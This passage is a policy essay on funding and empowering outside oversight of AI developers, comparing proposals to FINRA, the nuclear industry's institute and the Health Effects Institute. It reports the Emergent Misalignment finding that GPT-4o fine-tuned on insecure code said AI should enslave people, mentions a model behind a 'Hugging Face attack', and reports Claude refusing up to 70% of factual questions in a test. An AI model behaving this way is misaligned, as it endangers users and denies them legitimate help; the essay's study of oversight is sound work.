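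Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers is that the government could revoke the licence of one that neglected its duties. If this also ended the legal protection of every developer it had certified, developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But officials may not discover that a certifier was careless until something has gone wrong. Until then, the developers it certified would have less to fear from lawsuits, and so less reason to spend money on safety. A certificate that reduces liability has to improve safety by enough to outweigh this weaker incentive.

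### Universities

University researchers usually study closed models through the same services that companies sell to customers, and this access can be enough to find something important. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), a team from universities and nonprofits, used OpenAI's paid service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people, or gave dangerous advice. OpenAI had not reported that such narrow training could change a model so broadly.

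OpenAI's researchers later found a pattern inside the model that helped to explain the behaviour. Outsiders couldn't look for such a pattern in GPT-4o because they didn't have its weights. They could study the same effect in open-weight models, but those are usually weaker than the best closed ones.

Governments, foundations and sometimes AI companies pay for university research. A professor with a permanent job and no company money can criticise any developer. But companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that safety research involves, and a company can close a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith. Such a promise would place very little burden on a company, and legislators could make it compulsory.

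### Bodies run by the industry

Competitors have some skills that outside evaluators lack. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with dangerous plans. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. Each company paid for its own tests and depended on its rival for access. In September 2026, Musk called for all the leading developers, including several Chinese ones, to test one another's models before release.

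In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports the plan and quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside tests could become a "checkbox exercise". Bogen wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems that testers find.

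FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American securities brokers, who fund it through fees. It can fine brokers and ban them from the industry. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join and a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. If AI developers created their own body without such a law, a company that disliked a test result could leave.

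The American nuclear power industry is a better example of an industry that improved its own safety. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the heads of the other companies learn them, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums.

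That pressure did not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed harder, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees describes the case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and argues that the institute's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

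His title refers to the reason the companies cooperated, which was that a serious accident at one plant could ruin all of them. AI companies have some of the same incentive, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas most of the electricity companies served separate areas and had little to lose by sharing what they learned. Also, no American regulator can shut down an AI model. Without such a regulator, an AI standards body would probably resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, when members who did little faced no penalty.

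### Paying for research at arm's length

Outside researchers need money that no AI company can take away, and public grants are the simplest source. UK AISI started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its partners include the Canadian government, charitable funders, Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic. A company's contribution matters less when a public body chooses the projects. But a grant doesn't give a researcher access to unreleased models.

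A levy would make developers pay for outside research and testing without letting them choose who does it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's computing commitments alone would raise about $800 million over the life of those commitments, about eleven times what METR raised in six months. That much money could also buy outside researchers a lot of computing power, so they wouldn't have to rely on free credits from the company they are investigating.

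The Health Effects Institute studies the effects of air pollution. Since 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines have each paid about half of its core budget. An independent board governs the institute. One committee chooses the studies and a separate one reviews the results, so neither the agency nor a car maker can suppress a finding it dislikes.

The institute also showed how outsiders can check research that depends on confidential data. In the 1990s a Harvard study linked fine particles in the air to premature deaths, and the agency used it to justify strict new limits on these particles. Industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute appointed a separate team, which got access to the data, repeated the analysis and largely confirmed the results in 2000.

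AI companies could let a similar institute examine their training records without giving the records to competitors. The main difficulty would be speed, because the new analysis took about three years and most AI models are obsolete by then. An AI institute would need permanent staff and agreed access to records before a dispute began. It would also need a law or binding contract that kept the companies paying after an unwelcome result.

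### What outsiders could do with guaranteed access

Outsiders can already do a lot of safety research and testing without a company's help, including developing theory, designing tests, studying open-weight models and looking for dangerous behaviour in products on sale. They can also develop new safety techniques on small models, as Chen and colleagues did, but they need a company to test these techniques on a frontier model.

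With guaranteed access, outside evaluators could take over much of the checking that companies now do themselves. UK AISI could have tested the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 if it had been entitled to the finished version and enough time. METR could have searched OpenAI's training records for the causes of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators could also read models' unedited reasoning, test unreleased models, and check that a company had fixed a weakness in its monitoring. They could do all of this without owning the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each already allowed parts of it.

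A law granting access would also have to require companies to preserve evidence. If a company deletes a model after an incident, or makes it permanently unusable, nobody can test whether it would misbehave again. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but the law could require the company to keep it and let qualified investigators run it in a secure environment.

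Some safety work would still have to happen inside the companies. University researchers can't repeat the training of a frontier model to see whether different data would have prevented a failure, because they have neither the data nor the computing power. A government could in principle build them a facility for this, but it would cost far more than the budget of any existing institute. The company that runs the systems also has to protect a model during training, respond to an alert in the middle of the night and add safeguards to a product. A regulator can order a company to do these things, and an embedded evaluator can check whether it has.
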